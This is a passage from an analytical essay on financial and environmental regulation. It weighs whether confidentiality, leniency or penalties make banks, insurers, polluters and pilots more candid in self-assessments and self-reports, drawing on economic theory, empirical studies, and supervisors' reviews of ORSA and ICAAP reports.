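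The OCC's proposed definition is more relevant to self-assessments. The same business plan would be confidential in the OCC's files but not in the bank's, unless the bank had prepared it for a regulator in response to supervision. A bank could therefore publish a risk assessment written for its own use, but would still need permission to publish one written for its examiners. Simpson Thacher doubts that the line will be clear for internal documents that discuss regulatory problems.

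### Why silence can count against a firm

If firms may publish their assessments, investors can draw conclusions about those that don't. Economists have argued that this pressure can lead firms to disclose even when the law doesn't require it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider sellers who can prove how good their products are. Buyers assume the worst of a seller who says nothing, so every seller except the worst gains by disclosing. Prescott's five banks reveal their ratings one after another for the same reason.

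Confidentiality prevents investors from making this inference, though a supervisor who reads many firms' reports can still make it. The inference also fails under several conditions that often hold for risk reports.

Some firms may stay silent because disclosure is costly. Suppose firms' true values are spread evenly between zero and $100 million, and disclosure costs a firm $10 million because competitors or people suing the firm use the information. Firms worth less than $20 million will then stay silent. Investors will value silent firms at their average of $10 million, and a firm worth less than $20 million would have less than that left after disclosing.

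The inference is also weaker if some firms have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye showed that firms with bad news can then hide among them. Suppose there are 900 firms with values spread over the same range, and disclosure is free. A hundred have never studied a particular risk, so they have no evidence about what they are worth. The other 800 have studied it, and the 200 worth less than $25 million stay silent. Investors can't tell the 300 silent firms apart, so they value each at their average value, $25 million.

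The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a bland report reflects concealment or ignorance. Requiring every firm to assess the risk, as the ORSA rules do, makes ignorance a less plausible excuse. But a firm that fears the answer can do the assessment badly.

The theory also assumes that readers can check what firms say and notice what they leave out. If readers can't check claims, a weak firm can claim to be strong. Boilerplate makes omissions harder to notice, because a firm that writes two pages on flood risk seems to have covered the subject even if it never mentions its reinsurance limit.

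### Whether confidential supervision learns anything new

Publishing supervisors' findings would tell investors little if supervisors knew only what the market already knew. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested whether supervisors know more, using the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings of bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which also run from 1 to 5. Their data covered 25,245 examinations of 2,593 companies between 2005 and 2023.

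They first predicted each rating from the company's previous rating and its financial characteristics, plus market data for listed companies. The prediction explained 70 to 80% of the variation in ratings. They then tested whether actual ratings differed more from the predicted ones when examiners had better access to private information.

On-site examinations produced slightly larger gaps than remote ones, by 0.027 of a grade, or about 12% of the average gap. Gaps were slightly smaller, by 0.033 of a grade, when examiners were based 50 or more miles away. Visiting in person mattered mainly for privately held companies and made little difference for listed ones. That partly supports the critics, because examiners seem to add least where investors already have the most information.

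Investors couldn't make predictions this good because the previous rating is also confidential, so Beyhaghi and colleagues probably understate how much supervisors know that the market doesn't. But part of the gap reflects the examiner's temperament, since some examiners are consistently tougher than others. The study also can't separate what companies told examiners from what examiners found for themselves, so it provides little evidence about candor.

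Its other findings support both sides. When a company received a rating one grade worse than predicted, its assets fell by 5.9% and its capital ratios rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Private criticism can therefore change a company's behavior without pressure from investors. But examiners were most lenient during the global financial crisis and became more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. This fits Hoenig's complaint that supervisors go along with the industry when times are good, although it doesn't show that publication would have made them stricter.

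### Public reports can be boilerplate too

Since 2005 the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has required most listed American companies to include a section on "risk factors" in their annual reports. These sections show how companies describe their risks when they have to publish them. Many are long lists of dangers that any company could face, such as recession, competition and the loss of key staff.

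Research suggests that mandatory public risk disclosures are informative. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, John Campbell and colleagues (2014) measured how much companies wrote about different types of risk, including financial, legal and tax risk. Riskier companies wrote more, and they gave more space to the types of risk they were most exposed to. The disclosures were also reflected in share prices and in measures of how risky the shares were. But these findings concern how much companies wrote, and a company can write at length about lawsuits without disclosing which one it expects to lose.

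Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured something closer to candor. They used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, amounts of money, percentages and dates in each report's risk section, then divided the total by the section's length. The stock market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. So public reports vary in specificity, and readers benefit from the specific ones. However, the measure doesn't distinguish admissions from other specific statements, so "We have offices in Paris and Madrid" would score well.

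Yang Bao and Anindya Datta (2014) found more support for the skeptics in *Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures*. They used software to sort the disclosures into 30 types of risk and checked whether each type affected how risky investors thought the company was. About two-thirds had no detectable effect.

Fear of lawsuits pushes companies toward both more disclosure and more boilerplate. Under a 1995 law, a company has some protection from shareholder lawsuits over a wrong forecast if it included meaningful warnings with it. This rewards companies for listing every danger they can think of, but not for admitting that one has already arrived, which may prompt a lawsuit. Facebook, for example, warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Shareholders sued because the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so, and in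 2023 a federal appeals court allowed much of that claim to proceed.

The threat of lawsuits can also improve disclosure. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) compared companies before and after the SEC made disclosing risk factors compulsory. While disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the text more and wrote more readably. The gap narrowed after 2005 because the other companies improved. This is some of the best evidence that compulsory publication raises quality, although it concerns how long, up to date and readable the text was more than whether companies admitted anything damaging.

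Critics of secrecy can reply that boilerplate in public reports doesn't show that private reports are better. Researchers can measure boilerplate in annual reports because the reports are public, but only the agencies' own staff can study confidential ratings, as Mehran and Spatt point out. Under Hoenig's proposal, unlike the risk-factor rules, examiners who had seen the bank's files would check its account before publication.

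Outside readers may still be slow to notice what a company has changed. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared American companies' financial reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording tended to do worse afterwards, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. But share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors missed the changes. An investor who bet against the companies that changed their text and bought those that didn't could have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk would predict.

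## The case that penalties and checking matter more than the audience

A third view, common among economists who study law enforcement, treats the audience as one of several things a firm considers. A firm admits a weakness when it expects to lose less by admitting it than by hiding it and perhaps getting caught, whoever reads the report. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the standard account in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If the penalty for confessing is slightly lower than the average penalty people would face by staying silent, they confess, and the authorities don't have to investigate them.

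### The price of an admission

Suppose a bank has found an error in the model it uses to value its loans. The numbers here are invented. Telling the supervisor costs the bank 10, for extra capital and repairs. If investors hear about the error too, their reaction costs another 15. If the bank hides the error and the supervisor finds it, the bank still pays the 10, plus a penalty of 20 for concealment. Let *p* be the chance that the supervisor finds a hidden error.

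Let *p* be the bank's estimate of the chance that an error it hides will be discovered. If everything stays confidential, admitting the error costs 10 and hiding it costs 30*p* on average, so the bank admits it when *p* is above 1/3. If everything is public, admitting costs 25 and hiding costs 45*p* on average, so the bank admits the error only when *p* is above 5/9. Confidentiality therefore changes the bank's decision only when *p* is between 1/3 and 5/9. If *p* is 0.1, the bank hides the error under both rules, and if *p* is 0.8, it admits the error under both.

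Now suppose the supervisor keeps admissions private but publishes what it finds itself. The bank loses 10 by admitting and 45*p* by hiding, so it comes forward once *p* is above 2/9.

| What the public learns | Cost of admitting | Average cost of hiding | The bank admits if *p* is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10 | 30*p* | 1/3 |
| Admissions and discoveries | 25 | 45*p* | 5/9 |
| Discoveries only | 10 | 45*p* | 2/9 |

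The mixed rule produces the most admissions because fear of publicity now gives the bank a reason to be honest. This works only if admissions stay private. If half of them became public anyway, for example because the supervisor had to announce a capital add-on, the bank would lose 17.5 on average by admitting, and the threshold would rise to about 0.39, which is worse than under complete secrecy.

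Prescott and Slivinski's bank with the bad loans faced a similar choice. They used the example to argue against publication, but the same arithmetic shows how a supervisor could get candid reports without secrecy. If it forgave the 10 for banks that come forward, admitting in public would cost 15, and the threshold would fall from 5/9 to 1/3, the same as under complete secrecy. The supervisor could also raise the penalty for hiding, but at a one-in-ten chance of discovery, it would have to exceed 90 under complete secrecy and 225 under full publicity. Few supervisors can impose penalties that large on a weak bank without destroying it.

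Publication may also change *p*, the chance of discovery, because journalists, rivals and the bank's own staff can compare a public report with what they know. In this example, if publication raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, the bank would admit in a public report an error it would hide in a confidential one, which is the critics' case for publication.

The example leaves out the people who make the decision. A chief risk officer who expects to leave within two years may care little about a penalty the bank will pay in five years, but admitting the error raises the bank's costs now. In 2019, Australia's bank supervisor raised the capital requirements of three large banks after reading their self-assessments. The penalty of 20 also requires proof that the bank knew about the error, which is hard to get if nobody wrote it down.

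If penalties and checking matter more than the audience, a firm should be most candid within a single report about facts its supervisor could check, such as the terms of a reinsurance contract, and vaguest about matters like the quality of its management. If confidentiality were the main influence, a private report should be franker than a public one on both.

### How closer checking can leave a supervisor with less information

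The discussion so far has covered an error the bank already knows about. A bank can also decide how much to find out, and it may prefer not to look if it expects its supervisor to read whatever it finds.

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) presents a theory of this choice. It starts from the worry that banks use their best risk models for their own trading and show regulators models that understate the risk. In this theory, a regulator that demands to see every model can make things worse, even if looking at them takes no money or effort.

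In their example, a bank owes its lenders $1. It has $1 in cash and some other assets, and it can spend the cash on a project that pays $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. There are four equally likely conditions. The regulator cares about the total gain to lenders and shareholders, while the bank cares only about its shareholders.

| Condition | Chance of success | Value of other assets | Total gain from investing | Shareholders' gain from investing |
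|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.3 | −0.20 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

The conflict is over condition 2, where the project is bad but most of the loss falls on the lenders if it fails, because they get only $0.30 of the $1 they are owed. In condition 3 the project is equally bad, but the shareholders don't want it either because they have more of their own money at stake.

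The bank can build a precise model that identifies the condition, or a rough one that shows only whether it is condition 1. Suppose the regulator sees every model. If the bank builds the precise one, the regulator allows the project only in condition 4, and the shareholders gain 0.15 on average. If the bank builds only the rough one, the regulator allows the project in conditions 2, 3 and 4, because the three together have a small positive value. The shareholders then gain 0.185, so the bank builds only the rough model and invests in condition 3 by mistake.

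Now suppose the regulator promises to look only at the rough model. The bank builds both, shows the regulator the rough one and uses the precise one to avoid condition 3. The shareholders' average gain rises to 0.205 and the total gain doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, so the regulator does better by leaving the bank some private knowledge.

The result depends on how much the bank gains from knowing more. If it owes its lenders only $0.80, the shareholders earn 0.15 with the precise model and 0.125 with the rough one, even when the regulator sees everything. The bank therefore builds the precise model anyway, and the regulator should monitor it fully. In the general version, the regulator chooses the probability of discovering all the bank's models. Full monitoring is best when the bank gains a lot from information, because the bank will produce it regardless. It is also best when the bank gains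 very little, because the regulator would have to monitor so rarely to encourage more information that it would hardly benefit from it. Lighter monitoring is best for banks in between.

Leitner and Yilmaz also discuss penalties, but without a formal analysis. Penalizing the bank whenever a project fails encourages it to learn more, but may also scare it away from some good projects. Penalizing the bank only if it knew the project was bad avoids that problem, but gives it a reason to avoid finding out. The penalty of 20 for concealment in the earlier example is of the second kind. It makes a bank more likely to admit an error it has found, but can discourage it from investigating one it suspects.

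The theory is relevant to the ECB's request for documents that banks already use, because a bank that knows the ECB will read them may commission fewer. How many fewer is an empirical question, and two of the theory's assumptions fit self-assessments badly. It assumes that the regulator can't tell the bank which models to build, but insurance supervisors can order every insurer to calculate the effect of the same flood. It also assumes that the regulator can keep a promise not to look at the bank's private models, which would be hard after another bank had failed because of a risk that appeared only in its own.

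Banks can also make their reports look better if they know how the supervisor will check them. Zhao (2023), in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, studied whether regulators should reveal the models they use in stress tests. Revealing them helps a bank understand how its assets would perform in a bad economy, but it also shows a bank with weak assets how much a flattering report would help it pass. Zhao concludes that the regulator should reveal its models if passing a bad asset and failing a good one are about equally harmful, and keep them secret if one mistake is much worse. In Zhao's own model, banks manipulate their reports less when they gain less from passing and when the reporting rules give them less discretion.

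### The EPA's Audit Policy

Pollution control provides better evidence on admissions than banking does, because American regulators have offered polluters explicit rewards for reporting themselves. The brewer Coors's experience shows why rewards might be necessary, since other companies could reasonably conclude from it that they were better off not measuring their pollution. In the early 1990s Coors paid for a costly study of its own air pollution, found high emissions of volatile organic compounds and told the state of Colorado, which fined it $1.05 million. Coors eventually settled for $237,000 and agreed to spend millions on equipment to cut the emissions by a quarter.

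The federal Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 Audit Policy offers companies leniency in exchange for openness toward the regulator. A company that discovers a violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 can escape the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. The violation must not have seriously endangered the public, and the company must take steps to prevent a repeat. It must also give the EPA access to its staff and documents, including the part of its internal audit that revealed the violation.

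Jodi Short and Michael Toffel conducted the main study of who used the policy. For their working paper, *Turning Themselves In* (2005), they assembled a comprehensive dataset of disclosures and related them to inspections, enforcement, state laws, community pressure and facility characteristics. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently been inspected or faced an enforcement action, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also reported more, which Short and Toffel attributed to their prominence. The published version, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), concentrates on enforcement and, as its title suggests, interprets the disclosures as coerced.

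The third view predicts these results, since an inspection reminds managers that *p* is not zero. But inspectors visit the facilities they suspect, and those have more to confess, so part of the link may reflect the number of violations rather than the fear of discovery. This objection applies less to the finding about EPA initiatives if the agency targeted whole industries, though it may have picked industries with many violations.

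Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. He compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that regulators had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. He found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because regulators had already caught the comparison companies, often presumably through an inspection. Those companies are therefore a poor stand-in for companies that face little scrutiny. The design is better suited to showing how companies that confess differ from companies that get caught than to showing whether the threat of inspection makes a company confess.

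In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies reported under the policy were relatively minor compared with those the EPA found by its usual methods. Most were failures to file or keep proper records. Stretesky found the same tendency, and the Society of Environmental Journalists notes that the EPA itself said many of the reported violations were paperwork problems.

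The cost of admitting a violation helps to explain this. The policy forgives the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness, but a company may still have to install expensive equipment, as Coors did, and may face lawsuits from its neighbors. The cost that remains after the EPA's discount is close to zero for a missing form but can exceed the fine for a leaking tank. Risk self-assessments are likely to show a similar pattern, with firms readily admitting late documentation but reluctant to admit a flawed business model. If so, the number of admissions would be a misleading measure of candor.

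Companies may also gain from small admissions because regulators reward them with less scrutiny. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a company was policing itself well and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. A company could therefore report a few filing errors just to keep inspectors away. That doesn't seem to have been typical, because the companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, though they may already have been better run. If inspectors stay away for long enough, however, *p* falls and so does the reason to report. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an economic analysis of the policy, argues that self-reporting reduces the need for inspections but can't eliminate it, because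 the threat of inspection has to stay credible.

One group of researchers has proposed that regulators pay firms to admit violations instead of inspecting more often. Peng Sun of Duke University calculated that the reward should shrink as time passes between inspections, so that a firm gains by reporting a violation at once, according to ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018). This might work for chemical spills, which a regulator can count, but a supervisor who paid insurers for each weakness they reported would receive long lists of trivial ones.

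Evidence from financial reporting counts against the third view. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 listed companies over eight years, and 170 of the companies voluntarily corrected misstated earnings. Companies were more likely to come forward when their industry peers put informal pressure on them, and less likely when regulators imposed formal sanctions. Sanctions may have made managers more defensive or led them to expect worse consequences from an admission. In either case, an audience other than the regulator seems to have mattered.

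### Secrecy and leniency in state audit laws

Colorado responded to the Coors case with a law that protected companies' internal environmental audits, and many other states passed similar laws in the 1990s. These laws combined privilege and immunity. Privilege keeps an audit report out of legal proceedings, so regulators can't use it as evidence of anything beyond the violation the company reported. Immunity spares a company from penalties for violations it reports itself. Privilege roughly corresponds to secrecy and immunity to leniency, so the laws offer a rare chance to compare the two.

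The comparison is imperfect because privilege mainly keeps a company's words from being used against it, not from being read by the public. Companies usually lose it if they don't fix the violation promptly, and it doesn't cover information that other laws require them to report.

Short and Toffel's working paper found some evidence that immunity encouraged companies to report violations and no evidence that privilege did. This is the most direct support for the view that penalties matter more than secrecy. An earlier National Conference of State Legislatures survey of facilities' auditing practices found that neither immunity laws nor privilege laws made a difference. Two EPA officials, Stoner and Miller (1999), analyzed the survey in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*. The EPA had opposed the state laws, so the result supported its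 position. But Stoner and Miller did not conduct the survey, and its finding about privilege matches Short and Toffel's.

A study of pollution itself is less favorable to that view. In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Guerrero and Innes (2008) compared toxic emissions under different state laws, using 22,408 observations of 93 industries across the fifty states from 1989 to 2003. They controlled for fixed differences between industries and states, national trends, and factors such as industry size and equipment age.

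Privilege laws were associated with lower emissions, by 8.1% to 15.7% of the average, depending on the version of the analysis. Complete immunity was associated with higher emissions, by 4.5% to 11.7%. Limited immunity, modeled on the EPA's policy, was associated with lower emissions, although the estimates were not always statistically significant. It appeared to work best where only small businesses could claim it, with reductions of 8.7% to 11%. Government inspections fell in states with privilege or limited immunity and rose in states with complete immunity.

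Weaker incentives to prevent violations could explain the harm from complete immunity. Suppose a company can prevent a violation by spending 8. If admitting the violation later would cost 10, prevention is cheaper. If the state forgives nearly everything and admission costs 2, the company saves money by letting the violation happen and then reporting it. Guerrero and Innes include this trade-off in their model, where a company reports a violation only if the sanction for reporting is no higher than the expected sanction for silence. The sanction for reporting must be lower still if the company first has to pay for an audit. So leniency increases admissions but somewhat reduces prevention, and complete immunity seems to have reduced prevention too much to justify the extra admissions.

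Companies in states with audit privilege polluted less, yet Short and Toffel found no sign that they reported more violations. Privilege may have led companies to audit themselves and fix what they found without telling anyone. That may be a good outcome for pollution. If a bank or insurer did the same, it might be safer, as in Leitner and Yilmaz's example, but its supervisor would learn nothing.

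Neither set of findings cleanly separates the effects of immunity and privilege. Of the 22 states with immunity laws, all but New Jersey and Rhode Island also had privilege, and only four states had privilege alone. Estimates of the separate effects therefore depend heavily on six states. The emissions figures also come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which facilities report their own releases, so a law could appear to reduce pollution when it only made companies less forthcoming.

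### What pilots tell NASA

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known program that combines secrecy with leniency. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground, but United had warned only its own pilots.

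The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots and controllers distrusted it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licenses. In 1976 the agency handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA has since received roughly two million reports.

A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may call to ask for details. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date, as proof that the pilot reported. The anonymized report goes into a database that anyone can search. If analysts see an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert the FAA or the manufacturer.

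The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone unless they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot sent a report within ten days. The mistake must have been unintentional and must not show a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years.

A report takes a few minutes, and the waiver is worth having whenever there is any chance that the FAA will find out. So pilots have reason to report even when that chance, *p* in the earlier calculation, is too small for confidentiality or ordinary penalties to draw out an admission. The system probably collects more reports of mistakes that pilots think a controller noticed than of mistakes that nobody saw. NASA warns users that the reports are not a representative sample.

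The program's history also shows that the audience can matter. The FAA offered some protection from punishment in 1975, but people trusted the system only after the reports went to an agency that couldn't punish them. Pilots feared having the regulator read their reports, but they accepted a public database as long as their names were not in it.

Much of this doesn't carry over to a board that assesses its own firm. NASA can remove a pilot's name because the hazard matters more than the person, but a supervisor who received an ORSA without the insurer's name couldn't ask that insurer to raise capital. The pilot also describes a single past event, whereas a board describes a weakness that may persist and may cost the firm money for years to fix. And a pilot writes alone, soon after the event, while a firm's report passes through risk managers, committees and lawyers, who can each soften it.

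Pilots also have a stronger personal interest in the result because they fly the same routes as the people who will read the warning. A bank's shareholders, by contrast, can gain from a risk whose losses fall mostly on its lenders, as in condition 2 of Leitner and Yilmaz's example.

A separate FAA program waives fines for violations that airlines disclose themselves, and it has shown how leniency toward firms can go wrong. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks. It kept flying some of them after the disclosure, and an FAA supervisor who was on good terms with the airline allowed it. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only in 2008, after two of its inspectors had taken the matter to Congress. Southwest's admission was specific and damaging, but the waiver had removed the pressure to act on it.

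## What supervisors find in confidential reports from insurers and banks

European insurers and banks have been sending their supervisors confidential self-assessments for about ten years, insurers through the ORSA and banks through the ICAAP. Several supervisors have published summaries of their findings. These summaries mostly don't describe specific reports in which firms volunteered bad news, which is evidence against the claim that confidentiality alone makes firms candid. The same firms might still disclose even less if the public could read their reports.

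### Reviews of insurers' reports

The PRA wrote to British insurers in June 2015, while they were practicing for Solvency II. EIOPA (2017) pooled the experience of national supervisors, and BaFin, the German supervisor, gave its own findings in *ORSA Reports* (2017). Finansinspektionen, the Swedish supervisor, questioned insurers and read their reports for *Insurance Undertakings’ Own Risk and Solvency Assessments* (2019). The Isle of Man FSA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) covers small non-life insurers outside the EU, and EIOPA's *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise on the Use of Climate Change* (2025) covers only climate scenarios.

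| Review | What the supervisor examined | Main faults | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA, 2015 | "A significant number" of reports, most of them only at a high level | Too little evidence of stress testing in every report; ORSA policies often "far too generic" | Not measured |
| EIOPA, 2017 | Observations from 31 national supervisors up to the end of 2016 | Passive boards, missing risks, too much reliance on the standard formula | Good progress on procedures at most insurers |
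| BaFin, 2017 | Two or three reports from most German insurers | Old data, missing assumptions, blanket statements about senior management | Better on operational risk than the first reports |
| Finansinspektionen, 2019 | Questionnaire to 31 insurers, visits to three, and a reading of ORSA reports | Capital needs taken from the standard formula; unclear role of the board | Not measured |
| Isle of Man FSA, 2024 | Questionnaires from 93 insurers and desk reviews of ten | No reverse stress test at 29%; nearly half didn't consider extra capital for their own risks | Not measured |
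| EIOPA, 2025 | Climate scenarios at insurers with about 85% of the market but only 26% of firms | Judgments that differ more than the risks seem to; poor data | Clear improvement since 2021 |

Insurers seem to have learned the procedure faster than the substance. EIOPA reported that by the end of 2016 most had a working process with the right staff involved, but that boards weren't challenging crucial parts of it and most boards' strategic decisions didn't reflect the results. The PRA called the British reports "generally of a reasonable quality". They covered current risks and capital fairly well, but many named no emerging risks, and when an insurer accepted a material risk, its report didn't explain why. The PRA's November 2016 supervisory statement sets out what it expects from insurers but doesn't measure whether they had improved.

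Feedback from supervisors probably helped insurers improve their reports. By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 national supervisors had given insurers individual comments, and 20 had commented publicly on the quality of reports. BaFin saw better assessments of operational risk in later reports, and many insurers had begun to discuss risks that the capital calculation leaves out, such as damage to their reputation.

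The climate review has the clearest before-and-after comparison. EIOPA told insurers in April 2021 what it expected, published practical guidance in 2022 and checked the results in 2024. In 2021 few insurers used climate scenarios in the ORSA. By 2024 most of those in the sample did, many with figures, and a growing number linked the results to specific actions. But EIOPA had no comparison group of insurers without guidance, and EU lawmakers were meanwhile writing climate scenarios into the directive. The sample also leaves out most small insurers.

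Climate change is also an easy subject to be candid about. Even so, EIOPA found that insurers in countries with comparable exposures reached different conclusions about whether climate risk was material. Different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition could explain this. Many insurers also lacked detailed data.

### Does the standard formula fit?

Regulators designed the standard formula around a hypothetical average European insurer, so EIOPA expects every insurer to deviate at least slightly from the formula's assumptions. An insurer whose flood policies cluster in one valley, for example, could face much worse losses than the formula assumes.

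The Isle of Man, like the EU, makes insurers check for significant deviations. In a survey by the Isle of Man FSA, every insurer that made the check reported no material deviation. But the rule exempts class 12 insurers, which made up at least 53% of the 93 firms. The percentages the FSA gives for insurers' forecasting periods imply that no more than about two dozen made the check.

There are good reasons to suspect that insurers are evasive. An EU insurer that reports a significant deviation risks a capital add-on. EIOPA acknowledged that insurers might also fear having to build their own capital model, which is expensive. It replied only that the purpose of the ORSA is to improve risk management, without promising that they wouldn't have to build one. Finansinspektionen said that an insurer that identifies differences won't necessarily face further action, but attached a footnote on the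 rules for capital add-ons. It also found that insurers often explained why the formula suited them instead of discussing where it didn't.

These insurers may really have had no material deviations. The rule covers only material deviations, so an insurer with many small ones can honestly report none. The Isle of Man's review also covered only firms that the supervisor classes as low-impact.

How suspicious the result is depends on how common material deviations are. If 20 insurers made the check and one insurer in ten has a material deviation, the chance that none of the 20 has one is about 12%, which is unremarkable. If one in four has a material deviation, the chance falls to about 0.3%, and at least one insurer is almost certainly wrong or hiding something. The survey doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. The supervisor suggested that an actuary's help could produce a more detailed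 analysis, but didn't say whether its ten desk reviews contradicted any of the answers.

The Swedish survey suggests that ignorance or carelessness is at least as likely as concealment. Only nine of the 31 insurers had defined what would count as a significant difference, and only two of those had set a numerical threshold. An insurer that has no definition can report that nothing is significant without lying. EIOPA's guidelines also let insurers start with a qualitative analysis and stop there if it suggests that the deviation isn't significant.

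Insurers can also make deviations disappear by netting them against each other. Suppose the formula understates an insurer's flood risk by €5 million and overstates its risk from falling share prices by the same amount. The insurer might report no deviation overall, although its supervisor would want to know about the flood risk. BaFin found a number of German insurers offsetting risks in this way, which is allowed only under strict conditions. If an insurer doesn't plausibly justify the offsetting, BaFin can demand more evidence or disregard the offsetting.

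Some Swedish insurers reported significant deviations, mainly in market risk, and often calculated their size. Finansinspektionen thought the formula was more likely to misjudge insurance risk, since claims in Sweden may not follow the European average. Share prices are public, so this pattern fits the view that firms are franker about what a supervisor can check. But market risk is also easier for insurers to measure, so the pattern could appear even if they concealed nothing.

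Insurers were more willing to report skipped steps than expected shortfalls. On the Isle of Man, 29% of insurers said they hadn't done a reverse stress test, and 28% said their report didn't assess whether their risk management was adequate. Ten of the 31 Swedish insurers said they had ignored possible changes in their risks when forecasting whether they would meet the capital rules. But every Isle of Man insurer said it would meet its capital requirements in its main forecast, and nearly all said they would have enough cash. Companies that reported themselves to the EPA similarly favored disclosing paperwork violations. Admitting a missing test does little harm, and a supervisor who reads the report can see that it's missing.

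### What banks write about their own weaknesses

The ECB (2020) reviewed the ICAAP documents that 37 large banks, including all the euro area's global systemically important banks, submitted in April 2019. An ECB team and national experts completed a questionnaire about each bank's documents, and the bank's regular supervisors checked the facts. The reviewers recorded whether a bank had "elaborated" on a subject or only mentioned it. They counted repeating a keyword or copying the ECB's own guide as a mention, which gives a rough measure of boilerplate.

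The most revealing results concern the board's yearly capital adequacy statement.

| Subject in the statement | Banks that elaborated | Banks that only mentioned it | Banks that did neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stress testing | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Major changes to the ICAAP | 28 | 6 | 3 |
| Key figures, such as risk amounts and limits | 17 | 18 | 2 |
| Actions for keeping enough capital | 17 | 12 | 8 |
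| Weaknesses of the ICAAP | 14 | 11 | 12 |

Banks were less likely to elaborate on their weaknesses than on any other subject the ECB looked for. Few banks had no serious weaknesses to write about. In 2019 the ECB's supervisors rated about 69% of the banks they assessed as weak or inadequate on risk data and IT. Some banks may have described their weaknesses elsewhere in the package, since the ECB wants the statement to be concise. Others described them in the statement, which shows that candor is possible under these rules. The ECB praised the practice of listing weaknesses, analyzing how each might affect the conclusion about capital, and giving a date for fixing it.

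Few boards signed the statement as the ECB wanted. All members signed at only one bank in three, and nobody signed at one bank in four. Some signatures seemed to cover only a sentence or a short paragraph. Missing signatures weaken the penalty for a misleading statement, because a director who hasn't signed has less to lose if it turns out to be wrong.

The banks' own stress tests were also mild. In their harshest scenarios, their main capital ratio fell by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 points for the same banks in the 2018 stress test run by the European Banking Authority, an EU agency. Only one bank in ten had a harsher result in its own test, and one bank's capital ratio rose under stress. A bank is supposed to design its own scenarios around its particular weaknesses, so they should reduce its capital at least as much as a standard recession would.

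The ECB suggested that the scenarios were too mild or missed the banks' weak points, or that the banks didn't properly translate them into losses. Any of these problems could come from poor modeling or a wish to look strong. The banks' tests had become slightly harsher since 2015, when the average fall was 3.0 points.

Banks judged themselves less favorably in other parts of the assessment. Across a wider group of banks, their own estimates of total risk averaged 127% of the capital required by the general minimum rules, partly because the estimates cover more kinds of risk. The banks' own assessments were also slightly stricter than the combined general and bank-specific requirements when measured against the capital they counted as available. On average, risks used up 58% of capital in the banks' assessments and 52% under the requirements.

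These figures suggest that banks don't simply play down their risks in private, but the evidence is weak because the data had serious errors. Supervisors also found material deficiencies in half of the risk calculations they examined closely in 2019.

Banks had more room for optimism in how they defined available capital. One bank in three added hidden reserves, the amount by which assets are worth more than the accounts show, while only one in four deducted hidden losses. About half counted bonds that can absorb losses when a bank is in trouble, but only one in ten of those justified including them. Some banks probably do have more hidden reserves than losses. Still, the ECB doubted the overall result, because banks on average reported more capital than their strictest regulatory measure, even though investors had been valuing banks' equity less generously in previous years.

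### Generic text and concealment

Supervisors found a lot of boilerplate in the reports. Most German reports were long, but many described the insurer's risk management structure and the rules, which BaFin already knew. They often left out the assumptions behind the figures, so BaFin couldn't check them. In Sweden, many insurers put their capital needs at a round percentage of the standard formula's result, such as 120%, and rarely showed the calculation.

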